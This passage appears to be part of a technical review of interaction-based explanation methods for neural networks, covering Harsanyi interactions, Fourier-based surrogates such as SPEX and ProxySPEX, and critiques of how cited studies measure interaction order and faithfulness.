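Zhang and colleagues found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input. They counted an AND or OR interaction as salient if its effect was larger than 2 percent of the average difference between the scores of the full and the fully masked input. The averages changed little with model size.

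The researchers then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant to correct the average, and predicted the scores of all masked states. The R² was 0.997, varying by 0.002 between models, so the typical error was about 5 percent of the scores' standard deviation. For these inputs, this largely rules out thousands of negligible interactions adding up to a large effect. But the full input is only one of 1,024 states, so a high R² across all of them does not guarantee that its error is small.

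The fit was evaluated on the same 1,024 scores used to choose and fit its 100 terms. Choosing terms this way can find apparent structure in noise. If the scores were independent random numbers, their 100 largest Fourier coefficients would still explain about 43 percent of the variance. An R² of 0.997 is far higher, so the scores really are compressible. But this R² doesn't measure how well the method would predict scores it hadn't been fitted to.

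Results for ten variables also don't show how the number of salient interactions grows with the number of variables. The highest average was 79 out of 2,048. If that proportion stayed constant, an input with twenty variables would have about 81,000 salient interactions. If the number of salient interactions grew with the square of the number of variables, the same input would have about 316.

### Words that stay visible

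Most prompts have more than ten words, so the researchers have to leave some unmasked in every state. This affects the measured orders. If F is the set of words that always stay visible, the interaction measured for a set S of the chosen words is

I′(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ F of I(S ∪ T).

Every interaction between chosen and fixed words is thus counted below its true order. If we keep "never" visible in "never fails to impress" and mask only the other two words, the effect of "fails" becomes −2 + 4 = 2, the effect of "impress" becomes 2 − 2 = 0, and their interaction becomes −1 + 3 = 2. The third-order interaction is now part of a second-order one, and "fails" appears favorable.

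If few interactions exceed order three, therefore, few groups of more than three *chosen* words matter when the rest of the input is present. Each of those interactions could still require several of the fixed words as well. The choice of variables may also affect the result. Meaningful phrases picked by hand may show clearer combinations than a random selection would, and the ten most active blocks of an image are not typical of the rest.

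Zhang and colleagues say that a network may encode other kinds of patterns, which their method projects onto AND and OR interactions. The explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

### How the effects divide by order

Studies usually show the importance of each order by adding up its positive and negative effects separately. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured fifteen language models, from BERT to Gemma-3, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles, and report that the distribution of effects across orders varies between prompts. Zhang and colleagues found too few interactions of orders eight to ten to draw strong conclusions about them.

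Sums of effects do not directly measure the accuracy of a low-order explanation. In the three-word example, orders one, two and three account for 33, 47 and 20 percent of the total absolute Harsanyi effect, but for 21, 74 and 5 percent of the variance. The variance shares are the relevant ones for prediction. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) tested every combination of ten binary variables. Single effects explained 87.3 percent of the variance in a 7-billion-parameter model's log odds, and single effects and pairs together explained 96.8 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, single effects and pairs together explained 95.2 percent.

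### Interactions that recur in other inputs and models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether interactions reflect something the network has learned by looking for the same ones in different inputs. For a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, they divided 50 faces into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, this list covered 83.0 percent of a face's salient interactions. For PointNet and 100 motorbikes, the figure was 68.7 percent. Nine variables have 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions, so a random list of 100 would cover about 10 percent. The list seems to come from the same faces it was tested on, which would make the coverage somewhat too high.

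They also compared two pairs of language models: Qwen2.5-7B with a distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a distilled DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, and the score was for a token that both ranked as most likely. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Interactions of orders one and two were shared most often. Chen and colleagues had found the same tendency in 2024 between two sizes of BERT, between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image classifiers that recognize the digit 3.

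Chance alone would produce some of this tendency, because ten variables give only ten single effects but 252 possible interactions of order five. If two unrelated models each had eight salient effects of each kind, in random places and with random signs, they would share on average 40 percent of the single effects but less than 2 percent of the fifth-order interactions. Noise adds to the tendency, since it grows with order and makes a high-order interaction harder to find twice even in the same model. The joint fit used by Chen and colleagues has the opposite effect because it rewards agreement between models at every order, and later studies that adopt this procedure have the same bias.

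Lou and colleagues report that newer and more capable models share more interactions with each other than older ones do. They also compute the cancellation coefficient for whole groups of interactions instead of single orders, dividing the absolute value of a group's sum by the sum of its absolute values. Shared interactions had higher coefficients, meaning they cancelled less, and were mostly positive, so they contributed most of the full input's score. Interactions found in only one model tended to involve more words and to cancel each other, and Lou and colleagues conclude that they behave like noise.

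But cancellation is weak evidence for this. The seven Harsanyi interactions of "never fails to impress" have a ratio of 3/15, or 0.2, but they are not noise. "Fails" is unfavorable alone and favorable after "never", so describing the phrase correctly in AND terms requires effects of opposite sign. These effects partly cancel on the full phrase, but removing "never" leaves some of them uncancelled. A group of interactions can therefore contribute little to the score of the full input and still determine how the score changes when a word is deleted.

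### Which orders generalize

Two models could share an interaction because both learned the same mistake from similar data. To test whether interactions hold beyond a network's own training images, Zhang and colleagues split the training set of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, in half. They trained a VGG-16 image classifier on each half and measured how much of the first network's interaction effect also appeared in the second with the same sign.

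More than 70 percent of the first-order effect generalized in this sense, compared with 32.75 percent of the sixth-order effect. Across all orders, 42.7 percent of the positive effect and 31.6 percent of the negative effect generalized.

Agreement between the two networks fell sharply as the order increased, but it was still more than four times as high as chance at order six, compared with about 1.4 times at order one. These chance levels are rough estimates. At order one, half of the effects would agree if all of them were salient in both networks but had random signs. At order six, about 7 percent would agree if each network had 30 salient AND interactions in random places. Most of the sixth-order effect was specific to one network, but a substantial part apparently reflected patterns in the photographs. An explanation that stops at order two would omit that part.

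### High orders during training

The distribution of interaction orders changes as a network learns. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured interactions at successive points in the training of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, the language model BERT, and the 3D-shape network DGCNN. The input variables were ten randomly selected patches for images and individual tokens for text.

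Before training, interactions of middle order dominated, which is roughly what noise would produce. If each masked state of a ten-variable input had an independent random score, the typical size of an interaction of order k would be proportional to 2^(k/2). There are C(10,k) interactions of order k, so their combined strength would peak at order six.

In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions shrank almost to zero while low-order interactions grew. In the second phase, the networks gradually acquired interactions of increasingly high order. The second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

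Zhang and colleagues observed the same two phases in a VGG-16 they trained for 256 epochs (passes through the data). After 8 epochs, its interactions were mostly of orders one and two. Both studies rescaled the effects at each checkpoint because a network's scores tend to grow during training. Their curves therefore show how each order's share changes, and an order's share can fall even if its effects don't shrink.

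A low-order explanation becomes more accurate as the network improves in the first phase, but may become less accurate in the second, even if performance on the training data is still rising. The timing alone does not show that every new high-order interaction is overfitted. Networks might also learn useful complex patterns later than simple ones. One third of the sixth-order effect generalized, which suggests that some networks do.

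Fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further on a narrower task, seems to follow a similar course. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracked Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models as they learned tasks such as recognizing emotions in text. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, many high-order interactions that largely canceled each other disappeared. The interactions that remained throughout were mostly low-order and positive. Later, new high-order interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss grew. The paper proposes using this change as a signal to stop fine-tuning.

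The paper's definitions partly favor this result. An interaction counts as preserved only if it has stayed above the threshold at every step so far. If it drops below and then returns, it counts as newly emerged. Noise moves high-order interactions across the threshold more often than low-order ones, so even without any learning, they would gradually move from the preserved group to the newly emerged group.

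### Tasks that seem to need high orders

Arithmetic should be a difficult case for low-order explanations. In the question "What is 7 plus 5?", the answer 12 depends on both numbers and the operator. If any of the three is hidden, 12 is only one of many possible answers, so much of the evidence for it should appear only when all three are visible.

Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, sorted interactions by whether they involve numbers, operators, both or only background words. They found that language models solve problems with one operator using interactions between numbers and operators, as well as high-order interactions. Models that did poorly on these problems relied more on background words. For problems with two operators, interactions among the operators and among the numbers mattered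 more.

Wen (2025) explains in the slides for a conference talk that the evidence comes from seven models and hand-written problems, based on 6 templates with one operator and 29 with two. The score was the cosine similarity between the model's internal features for the masked problem and for the complete one, not the log odds of the answer. A high-order interaction in this score means that the features resemble those of the complete problem only when many words are visible together. The answer probably depends on those features, but the score does not measure how much.

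The slides also define the strength of an order as an average over its interactions, while the studies of sharing and training use sums. With ten variables, sixth-order interactions could average a twentieth of the strength of single effects and still add up to about the same total, because there are 210 of them and only ten single effects. The arithmetic results therefore aren't directly comparable with the counts and sums for ordinary text, though they are good evidence that high orders matter for some tasks.

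Legal judgment is another task where combinations should matter, since a verdict depends on who did what to whom. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) tested two general and two legal language models. Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases from each case. Sixteen experts and volunteers then labeled each phrase as relevant to the verdict, irrelevant, or forbidden (for example, because it described another person's actions).

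Low-order interactions dominated in all the models, and more than half of the interaction effects were unreliable by the study's standard. An AND interaction counted as reliable only if it included at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The researchers divided each OR interaction's effect equally among its phrases and counted the relevant phrases' share as reliable. Roughly 60 percent or more of the effects canceled each other.

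In one case, Andy bit Charlie and slightly injured him, and Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. The model SaulLM-7B correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. "Slightly injured" contributed 0.47 to the score for this verdict and "bit" 0.33. But "with a shovel" contributed 0.93 and "death" −1.04, although both describe what Bob did. Only 41.5 percent of the effect was reliable, compared with 44.5 percent for BAI-Law-13B, the other legal model.

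Of the ten phrases in this case, four were relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. A model that gave every phrase the same individual effect and had no interactions would score 40 percent. Both legal models scored only slightly higher, which supports the study's conclusion that they largely reacted to violent words without connecting them to the right person.

The scoring rule can also penalize correct reasoning. Suppose "death" raises the score for a verdict against Andy, and the combination of "hit" and "death" lowers it by the same amount because Bob struck the fatal blow. The two effects correctly cancel, but the study would count both as unreliable because each includes a forbidden phrase.

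The names "Andy" and "Bob" are not among the ten phrases, so they stay visible in every masked state. Any interaction between "Bob" and "with a shovel" therefore appears as a first-order effect of "with a shovel". This may partly explain why low-order interactions predominate, and it would most affect interactions that connect people with their actions.

The study presents the predominance of low-order interactions as a challenge to the belief that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But the score was the log odds of the verdict directly after the case description, before the model could write out any reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning first can split a complicated judgment into many steps, each of which might need only a few words of the preceding text. Its reasoning could therefore be complex overall even if the interactions at each step were low-order.

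Even in these cases, a combination of three phrases could matter. In a robbery case, SaulLM-7B had an interaction of 0.22 between the victim's occupation, "a judge", and the phrases "a day's work" and "belongings". When the researchers changed the occupation to "a volunteer", the interaction fell to 0.06 and the model's verdict changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". They think interactions that include the occupation were an important reason for the change in verdict, but the substitution could also have altered other effects.

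## How well first-order and higher-order explanations predict masked long prompts

A prompt of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ masked states, far too many to run a model on them all. Researchers can still test an explanation by running the model on a random sample of masked states and fitting a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's score from which variables are left unmasked. They then compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's scores on new masked states. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the scores that the surrogate explains. A surrogate that always predicts the average score has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R².

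Testing on the new states checks for overfitting, which the exhaustive studies did not do because they chose and tested their interactions on the same 1,024 scores. A surrogate with enough terms can fit any sample, including its noise, but it will then predict new states badly.

### Sparse linear surrogates

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits surrogate models to find which sentences in a prompt lead a language model to its response. The variables are the sentences of a context such as a Wikipedia article, and masking a sentence means deleting it. The score is the log odds that the model generates its original response word for word. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half, records the score, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a linear surrogate that predicts the score as a constant plus one number for each sentence kept.

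In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 masked states. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 sentence weights from 32 scores, so ContextCite uses lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually found few relevant sentences even in long contexts, counting a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two.

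Two sentences had most of the influence in the Antarctica example, so the scores formed four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. Deleting both changed the log odds by about the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone, as in a linear surrogate. If either sentence alone had had the same effect as both together, three of the clusters would have had nearly the same score, and no linear surrogate could have matched all four.

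Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that linear surrogates are often quite faithful. One of their two main tests was a rank correlation, which measures whether a surrogate correctly ranks masked states by how likely they are to produce the response. A surrogate can score well on this test and still give the wrong size for each deletion's effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applied the same method to single tokens, also with fewer masked states than variables.

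Linear surrogates had lower R² in later measurements. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset that ContextCite also used, the best linear fits explained only 38 to 53 percent of the variance, depending on prompt length. Even a fairly high R² does not rule out strong interactions. If two sentences raise a response's score only when both are present, the best linear fit still explains two thirds of the variance, because each sentence raises the score on average.

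### Why SPEX uses Fourier coefficients

The surrogates with higher R² values include combinations, but long prompts have too many combinations to list. Spectral Explainer (SPEX; Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding those with large effects without examining all the others. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it identifies the pair "never fails", while first-order methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive values.

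SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients instead of Harsanyi interactions. To calculate the Fourier coefficient of a set of words, we multiply the score of each masked state by +1 if an even number of those words are masked and by −1 if an odd number are, then average over all masked states.

Harsanyi interactions amplify noise in the scores, while Fourier coefficients reduce it by averaging. With ten variables, independent noise of 0.01 in each score becomes 0.32 in the interaction of order ten and 0.0003 in every Fourier coefficient. Kang and several of the same co-authors had earlier designed an algorithm that searched for Harsanyi interactions directly, but it failed in practice because of the amplified noise.

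We can convert the Fourier coefficients c(S) into Harsanyi interactions afterwards:

I(S) = 2^|S| · Σ over all T that contain S of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · c(T).

In the invented example from the first section, "never" and "fails" together have a coefficient of 1.375 and all three words have one of 0.375, so the interaction of the pair is 4 × (1.375 − 0.375) = 4. The factor 2^|S| again amplifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in a coefficient of order five becomes an error of 0.32 in the corresponding Harsanyi interaction. Computing the coefficients first helps because SPEX can set the many small ones to zero before the conversion, which removes their noise.

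Using Fourier coefficients also has a drawback, because a score that is sparse in Harsanyi interactions may not be sparse in Fourier coefficients. The twenty-word passphrase has one Harsanyi interaction but more than a million Fourier coefficients, each about one millionth in size, so SPEX would find none of them.

### Coded masks

SPEX first gives each word a random string of eight bits. It then makes one masked version of the text for each of the 256 possible eight-bit keys. It keeps a word if the key and the word's string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and masks it otherwise. Most of the masked versions contain about half of the words.

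A Fourier transform of these 256 scores gives 256 totals. Each of the 2ⁿ coefficients contributes to exactly one total, which depends on the bit strings of the words in its set. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one of them. With 100 large coefficients, each has about a two-thirds chance of being the only large one in its total. SPEX repeats the procedure with three different assignments of bit strings, so only about 3 percent of the large coefficients would share a total with another large one all three times.

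SPEX still has to identify the set of words each large coefficient belongs to. It reruns the same 256 masks but switches a chosen group of words, masking those it had kept and keeping those it had masked. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the words in its set. For example, switching either "never" or "fails" alone reverses the sign of the coefficient for that pair, while switching only "impress" leaves it unchanged.

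Switching each word in turn would identify any set, but a text of 900 words would need 900 repetitions. SPEX needs only 50 because it chooses the groups with a BCH code, an error-correcting method from digital communications. The code tolerates some wrong signs, whether caused by noise or by smaller coefficients in the same total. In the standard setting, the basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the order of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right. SPEX also has a decoder that accounts for how clear each sign is and sometimes succeeds with more errors. The standard setting still favors low orders, which Kang and colleagues justify by observing that most large coefficients involve fewer than five variables.

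After identifying a set, SPEX estimates its coefficient by averaging over the repetitions and subtracts the estimate from the totals. Another large coefficient may then be the only large one left in its total, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds no new sets.

For 900 words, SPEX runs the model 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 times. A regression with a term for every group of up to five words would have nearly five trillion coefficients. SPEX therefore makes the search feasible, but tens of thousands of runs for one explanation still take a lot of compute with a large model.

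### R² on reviews and question answering

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For 160 film reviews, the variables were words and the score was the output for a positive review from DistilBERT, a small language model. They also used 100 examples each from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or sorting. The variables were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP. For both, the score measured how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to generate the answer it had given to the full prompt.

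Each surrogate was tested on 10,000 random masks per input, with masked words and sentences replaced by a token for unknown text. The table gives average R² for selected input lengths. The first-order fit uses Banzhaf values, and the second-order fit adds a term for every pair, which took too much computation for longer inputs.

| Dataset and number of variables | SHAP | First-order fit | Second-order fit | SPEX |
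|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | −6.77 | 0.62 | | 0.76 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | −0.23 | 0.48 | | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
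| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | | 0.63 |

For inputs of up to 14 variables, the researchers had more training masks than there are masked states, so the results for the shortest inputs are closer to an exhaustive measurement than to a test on new states. They show roughly how the variance divides by order. In short reviews, single words explained 84 percent of the variance and pairs another 12 percent. In short HotpotQA prompts, single sentences explained 38 percent. Adding pairs raised this to 63 percent, triples to 77 percent and groups of four to 84 percent.

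A person can answer any of these HotpotQA questions from at most three sentences. If the model's score depended only on whether three particular sentences were all present, the best fits of orders one, two and three would explain 43, 86 and 100 percent of the variance. The measured R² rises more slowly, and an explanation that includes every individual sentence, pair and triple still leaves almost a quarter of the variance unexplained. The number of sentences a person needs is therefore a poor guide to the order needed to explain the model's score.

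For inputs of 32 to 63 variables, the second-order fit was nearly as good as SPEX on two datasets and slightly better on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement over a linear explanation at this length therefore came from pairwise interactions. For longer inputs, Kang and colleagues could compare SPEX only with first-order methods. The linear fits used at least 20 masks per coefficient, so they were probably close to the best a linear explanation can do. SPEX may have missed some interactions, so a sparse explanation with a higher R² could exist.

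The results for the longest reviews need some caution. DistilBERT normally accepts at most 512 tokens, so many of the words in those reviews may have had no effect on the score. Random masks also vary less in the share of words they keep as texts get longer. With 1,000 words, almost every test mask keeps between 450 and 550. An R² of 0.71 therefore measures prediction accuracy on texts with about half their words missing, and accuracy on the intact text could be much higher or lower.

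### Why Shapley values can have a negative R²

SHAP estimates Shapley values, and even exact Shapley values can do worse on this test than a constant prediction. In the three-word example, the exact values have an R² of −0.53, compared with 0.21 for the best linear fit.

Shapley values must add up to the difference between the scores for the blank and full inputs. Their average prediction over random masks is therefore the midpoint between those two scores, whatever the actual average is. In the example, the midpoint is 1.5 and the actual average is 0.125. The total squared error of the Shapley values is 15.5 higher than that of the best linear fit, and 15.1 of that comes from the gap between the averages. Subtracting 1.375 from every prediction would raise the R² to 0.19, almost the best possible for a linear explanation. The values for the individual words are therefore nearly as good as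 the best fit, and the constant causes most of the extra error.

The remaining difference comes from interactions of odd order. In terms of Fourier coefficients, the best linear fit gives variable i the value 2c({i}), while the Shapley value is

φ(i) = 2 · Σ over all S that contain i and have odd size of c(S) / |S|.

For "never", this gives 2 × (0.375 + 0.375/3) = 1, compared with 0.75 for the best fit. The large coefficient for "never" and "fails" affects neither number.

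An error in the constant lowers R² more for longer texts. Suppose a text has n words that contribute equally to a total effect D. If we mask each word independently with probability one half, the score has a standard deviation of D/(2√n), which shrinks as n grows. If the midpoint differs from the actual average by 5 percent of D, R² falls by 0.01n, or 0.1 for 10 words and 10 for 1,000 words. This probably explains much of SHAP's decline from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17.31 on the longest, although errors in estimating the Shapley values may also have contributed.

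A negative R² is therefore no sign that the Shapley values themselves are wrong.

### Removing the most influential parts

Random masks remove about half of a prompt, so Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing only a few parts. They used each surrogate to choose the set of r variables whose removal should change the score most, then removed that set and measured the actual change. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods, and on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of that length it did better than every alternative. On longer inputs, removing the variables SPEX chose changed the score more than removing those chosen by first-order methods.

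Human annotators marked the sentences in each HotpotQA prompt that were necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences in its top ten interactions per prompt than third-order indices did. In a prompt of 128 sentences, its largest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The comparison measures the share of marked sentences within each interaction, so interactions that combine marked sentences wrongly would also score well.

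Another experiment used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The models had to judge whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", a combination typical of the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original.

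Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right only 11.8 percent of the time on the same problem. SPEX gave negative values to many words in the final sentence, which warns that pulling the lever could cause physical strain. That warning is another reason not to pull the lever, so it should have made the correct answer easier. But accuracy rose to 20.8 percent when Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence. This is more direct evidence for the explanation than a high R², because a change it suggested improved the model's answers. However, this is a single prompt, and most answers were still wrong.

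### Hierarchies and boosted trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a further regularity to reduce the number of model runs by about a factor of ten. When a large set of variables has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. To measure this, they took the sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one variable at a time from each, and calculated how often the resulting smaller set was also among the top k. On 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this rate averaged consistently above 80 percent.

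Part of this result follows from the definition. Removing the variable from a one-variable set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the average score. If that coefficient is among the top k, every one-variable set on the list passes automatically.

The hierarchy also doesn't imply that the smaller groups matter by themselves, because a single Harsanyi interaction produces Fourier coefficients for all its subsets. For example, a score that is 1 when five particular words are all present and 0 otherwise has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size. The measure is 100 percent for those 32 coefficients, even though the score stays at 0 when any four or fewer words are present and everything else is masked.

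ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy by fitting gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree might split first on whether "never" is present and then, in each branch, on whether "fails" is. ProxySPEX converts each tree exactly into Fourier coefficients, working upward from the leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the coefficients without the splitting variable, and half their difference gives the coefficients with it. A split on "fails" below a split on "never" can therefore produce coefficients for each word and for the pair. ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and captioned images.

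Trees choose their splits one at a time, so they easily find an interaction if some of its variables already have an effect on average. They have trouble if none of the smaller sets within the interaction has a large coefficient. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random sets of five variables, with no coefficients for smaller sets, and the trees predicted it poorly. No single split reduces the error on such a function, so the error provides no basis for choosing the right variables.

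The main tests used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 image patches and words. DistilBERT scored the reviews, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored the images. For DROP and HotpotQA, the paper lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters in its main text but one with 3 billion in its appendix. The number of training masks ranged from 2n·log₂(n) to 8n·log₂(n), or about 7,000 to 28,000 for a text of n = 400 words.

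Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 percent more faithful than a linear surrogate fitted with lasso. As Butler and colleagues added masks, ProxySPEX kept improving but the linear surrogate stopped, which is good evidence that the linear surrogate lacked interaction terms rather than data. SPEX, which relies on sparsity alone, could compete with the linear surrogate only at the larger mask budgets.

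In the removal test, deleting the variables selected by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than deleting those selected by the linear surrogate. With the same masks, SPEX did better than the linear surrogate only on the reviews. To reach the same faithfulness as ProxySPEX, SPEX took about three times as long on the reviews and five times as long on the images.

### Correcting the trees

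ProxySPEX explains its fitted trees, which may differ from the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduces ProxySHAP, a 2026 method that can correct for this difference. Because the indices are linear, an index of the model's score equals the index of the trees plus the index of the difference between the model's score and the trees' output. ProxySHAP calculates the index of the trees exactly and estimates the index of the difference from the sampled masks.

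The correction can make the estimate worse. When ProxySHAP estimates Shapley interactions up to order k from m masks, the variance of the correction grows in proportion to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of input variables. For triples in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, m would have to be much larger than a million to keep this variance small. The paper recommends the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables and otherwise uses the trees alone.

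Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interaction indices more accurately than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. This comparison measured how close the estimates were to the true indices, not how well they predicted the model's score on new masks. The researchers computed the true indices by exhaustive evaluation only for inputs of up to 25 variables. For tabular data with more variables, they could compute them because the model being explained consisted of trees, which may favor a tree-based method like ProxySHAP. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on several other kinds of model, including language and image models.

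One of the larger tests on a model that isn't tree-based used CLIP on 200 image–text pairs, with about 60 to 72 variables each. Exact values were not available, so the researchers inserted and deleted variables in the order given by each explanation and measured the effect on CLIP's score. With the same amount of computation, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better results than ProxySPEX and the original regression method. The correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

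### Small models and fixed answers

Almost all of these measurements come from small models such as DistilBERT, CLIP and versions of Llama with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini appears only in the trolley example. Larger models might rely on more higher-order interactions because they can combine more information, or on fewer because they can recover missing words from context. The R² results don't show which is more likely.

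For question answering, the score is based on the perplexity of one fixed answer, which measures how improbable its original wording is under the model. If deleting a sentence makes the model phrase the same answer differently, the score may fall although the meaning has not changed. If the answer does change, the score does not show what the new one is. The model also predicts each word of the fixed answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier words. In "Buenos Aires", for example, "Aires" is easy to predict from "Buenos", so the score depends mostly on how the prompt affects the probability of "Buenos".

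Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the score is not sparse. Testing on new masks usually reveals this failure as a low R², but it cannot reveal an interaction like the one in the passphrase example, because random masks almost never trigger it.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, graded SPEX on five levels of evidence. Bin Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX. They gave SPEX partial credit for its faithfulness, its comparison with human annotations and its use on different kinds of model, but noted that researchers had tested it on only a handful of datasets. They also found that combinations of words are difficult to interpret, and that the HotpotQA annotators had marked relevant passages without saying how they should combine. SPEX received no credit for giving different users a shared understanding or for leading to successful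 interventions. Giving no credit for interventions seems slightly harsh given the trolley experiment, although deleting one sentence falls far short of the prospective trials that Sanchez and Yu have in mind.

### Where pair effects concentrate in language

Long prompts would be easier to explain if we knew in advance which words are likely to interact. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked for patterns in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing tokens from the text on both sides. They used Wikipedia sentences of up to 50 tokens and measured the interaction of tokens A and B as

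‖p − p(without A) − p(without B) + p(without A and B)‖ / ‖p‖,

where p is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to all possible tokens and ‖p‖ is its length as a vector.

Singhvi and colleagues call this a Shapley-Taylor index, but it uses only the context in which all the other tokens are present, instead of an average over contexts. For a single score, the numerator would be the absolute value of the sum of all Harsanyi interactions, of any order, that contain both A and B. A large value shows that the effects of A and B aren't additive, but the two tokens may be part of a larger interacting group. The formula also discards the sign because it takes a norm.

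Distance had the strongest influence on interaction strength. Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when both were further from the token being predicted. At short distances, interactions were much stronger in GPT-2 than in BERT. Singhvi and colleagues interpret the decline with distance to mean that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, where each word contributes separately.

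First-order explanations of long prompts would work better if distant tokens interacted weakly compared with their separate effects. The measurement does not establish this, because it divides the interaction by the length of the full output rather than by the effects of the two tokens. Distant tokens usually have less influence of any kind, so their interaction could shrink even if it stayed equally large relative to their separate effects.

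Singhvi and colleagues also counted the grammatical links between two words, such as the one between an adjective and its noun, and compared only pairs at the same distances in the text. Wherever they found a statistically significant correlation, words with fewer links between them interacted more strongly. The pattern was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words far apart in the sentence.

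Idioms such as "break a leg" should also produce interactions, since their meaning does not follow from the separate words. In BERT, tokens within the same fixed expression interacted more than average at all distances, most clearly when the model was predicting a nearby token. In GPT-2, they did so mainly at longer distances. Pieces of the same word interacted more weakly in BERT, perhaps because one piece makes the others easy to predict.

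Tsai and colleagues found a similar effect in a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". The words "blown" and "away" had the largest value of any pair under Faith-Shap (0.293), Shapley-Taylor (0.345) and the Shapley interaction index (0.318). This agreement suggests that the finding does not depend on how an index divides higher-order interactions, though the evidence comes from only one sentence.

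In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) examine token pairs in Gemma 3, a newer language model, to measure how much one token's presence changes the value that an explanation assigns to the other. To find the influence of token j on token i, they keep i present and calculate j's Shapley value, using the value assigned to i as the score.

If the explanation consists of Shapley values, the influences in the two directions are equal and add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor index. In the three-word example, "never" has a Shapley value of 1, which is the sum of −1 from the word alone, 2.5 from the presence of "fails" and −0.5 from the presence of "impress".

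For Gemma 3, Baniecki and colleagues used AttnLRP, which traces the model's output back through its layers to the input tokens. The most important pairs included "honey" and "butter" in a question about a vegan recipe, and "chest" and "ct" in a prompt about a medical scan. With this method, one token's effect on another can differ from the reverse effect, and a single number for the pair would hide this difference. For example, the presence of "embolism" increased the value of "pulmonary", but removing "pulmonary" would have increased the value of "embolism".

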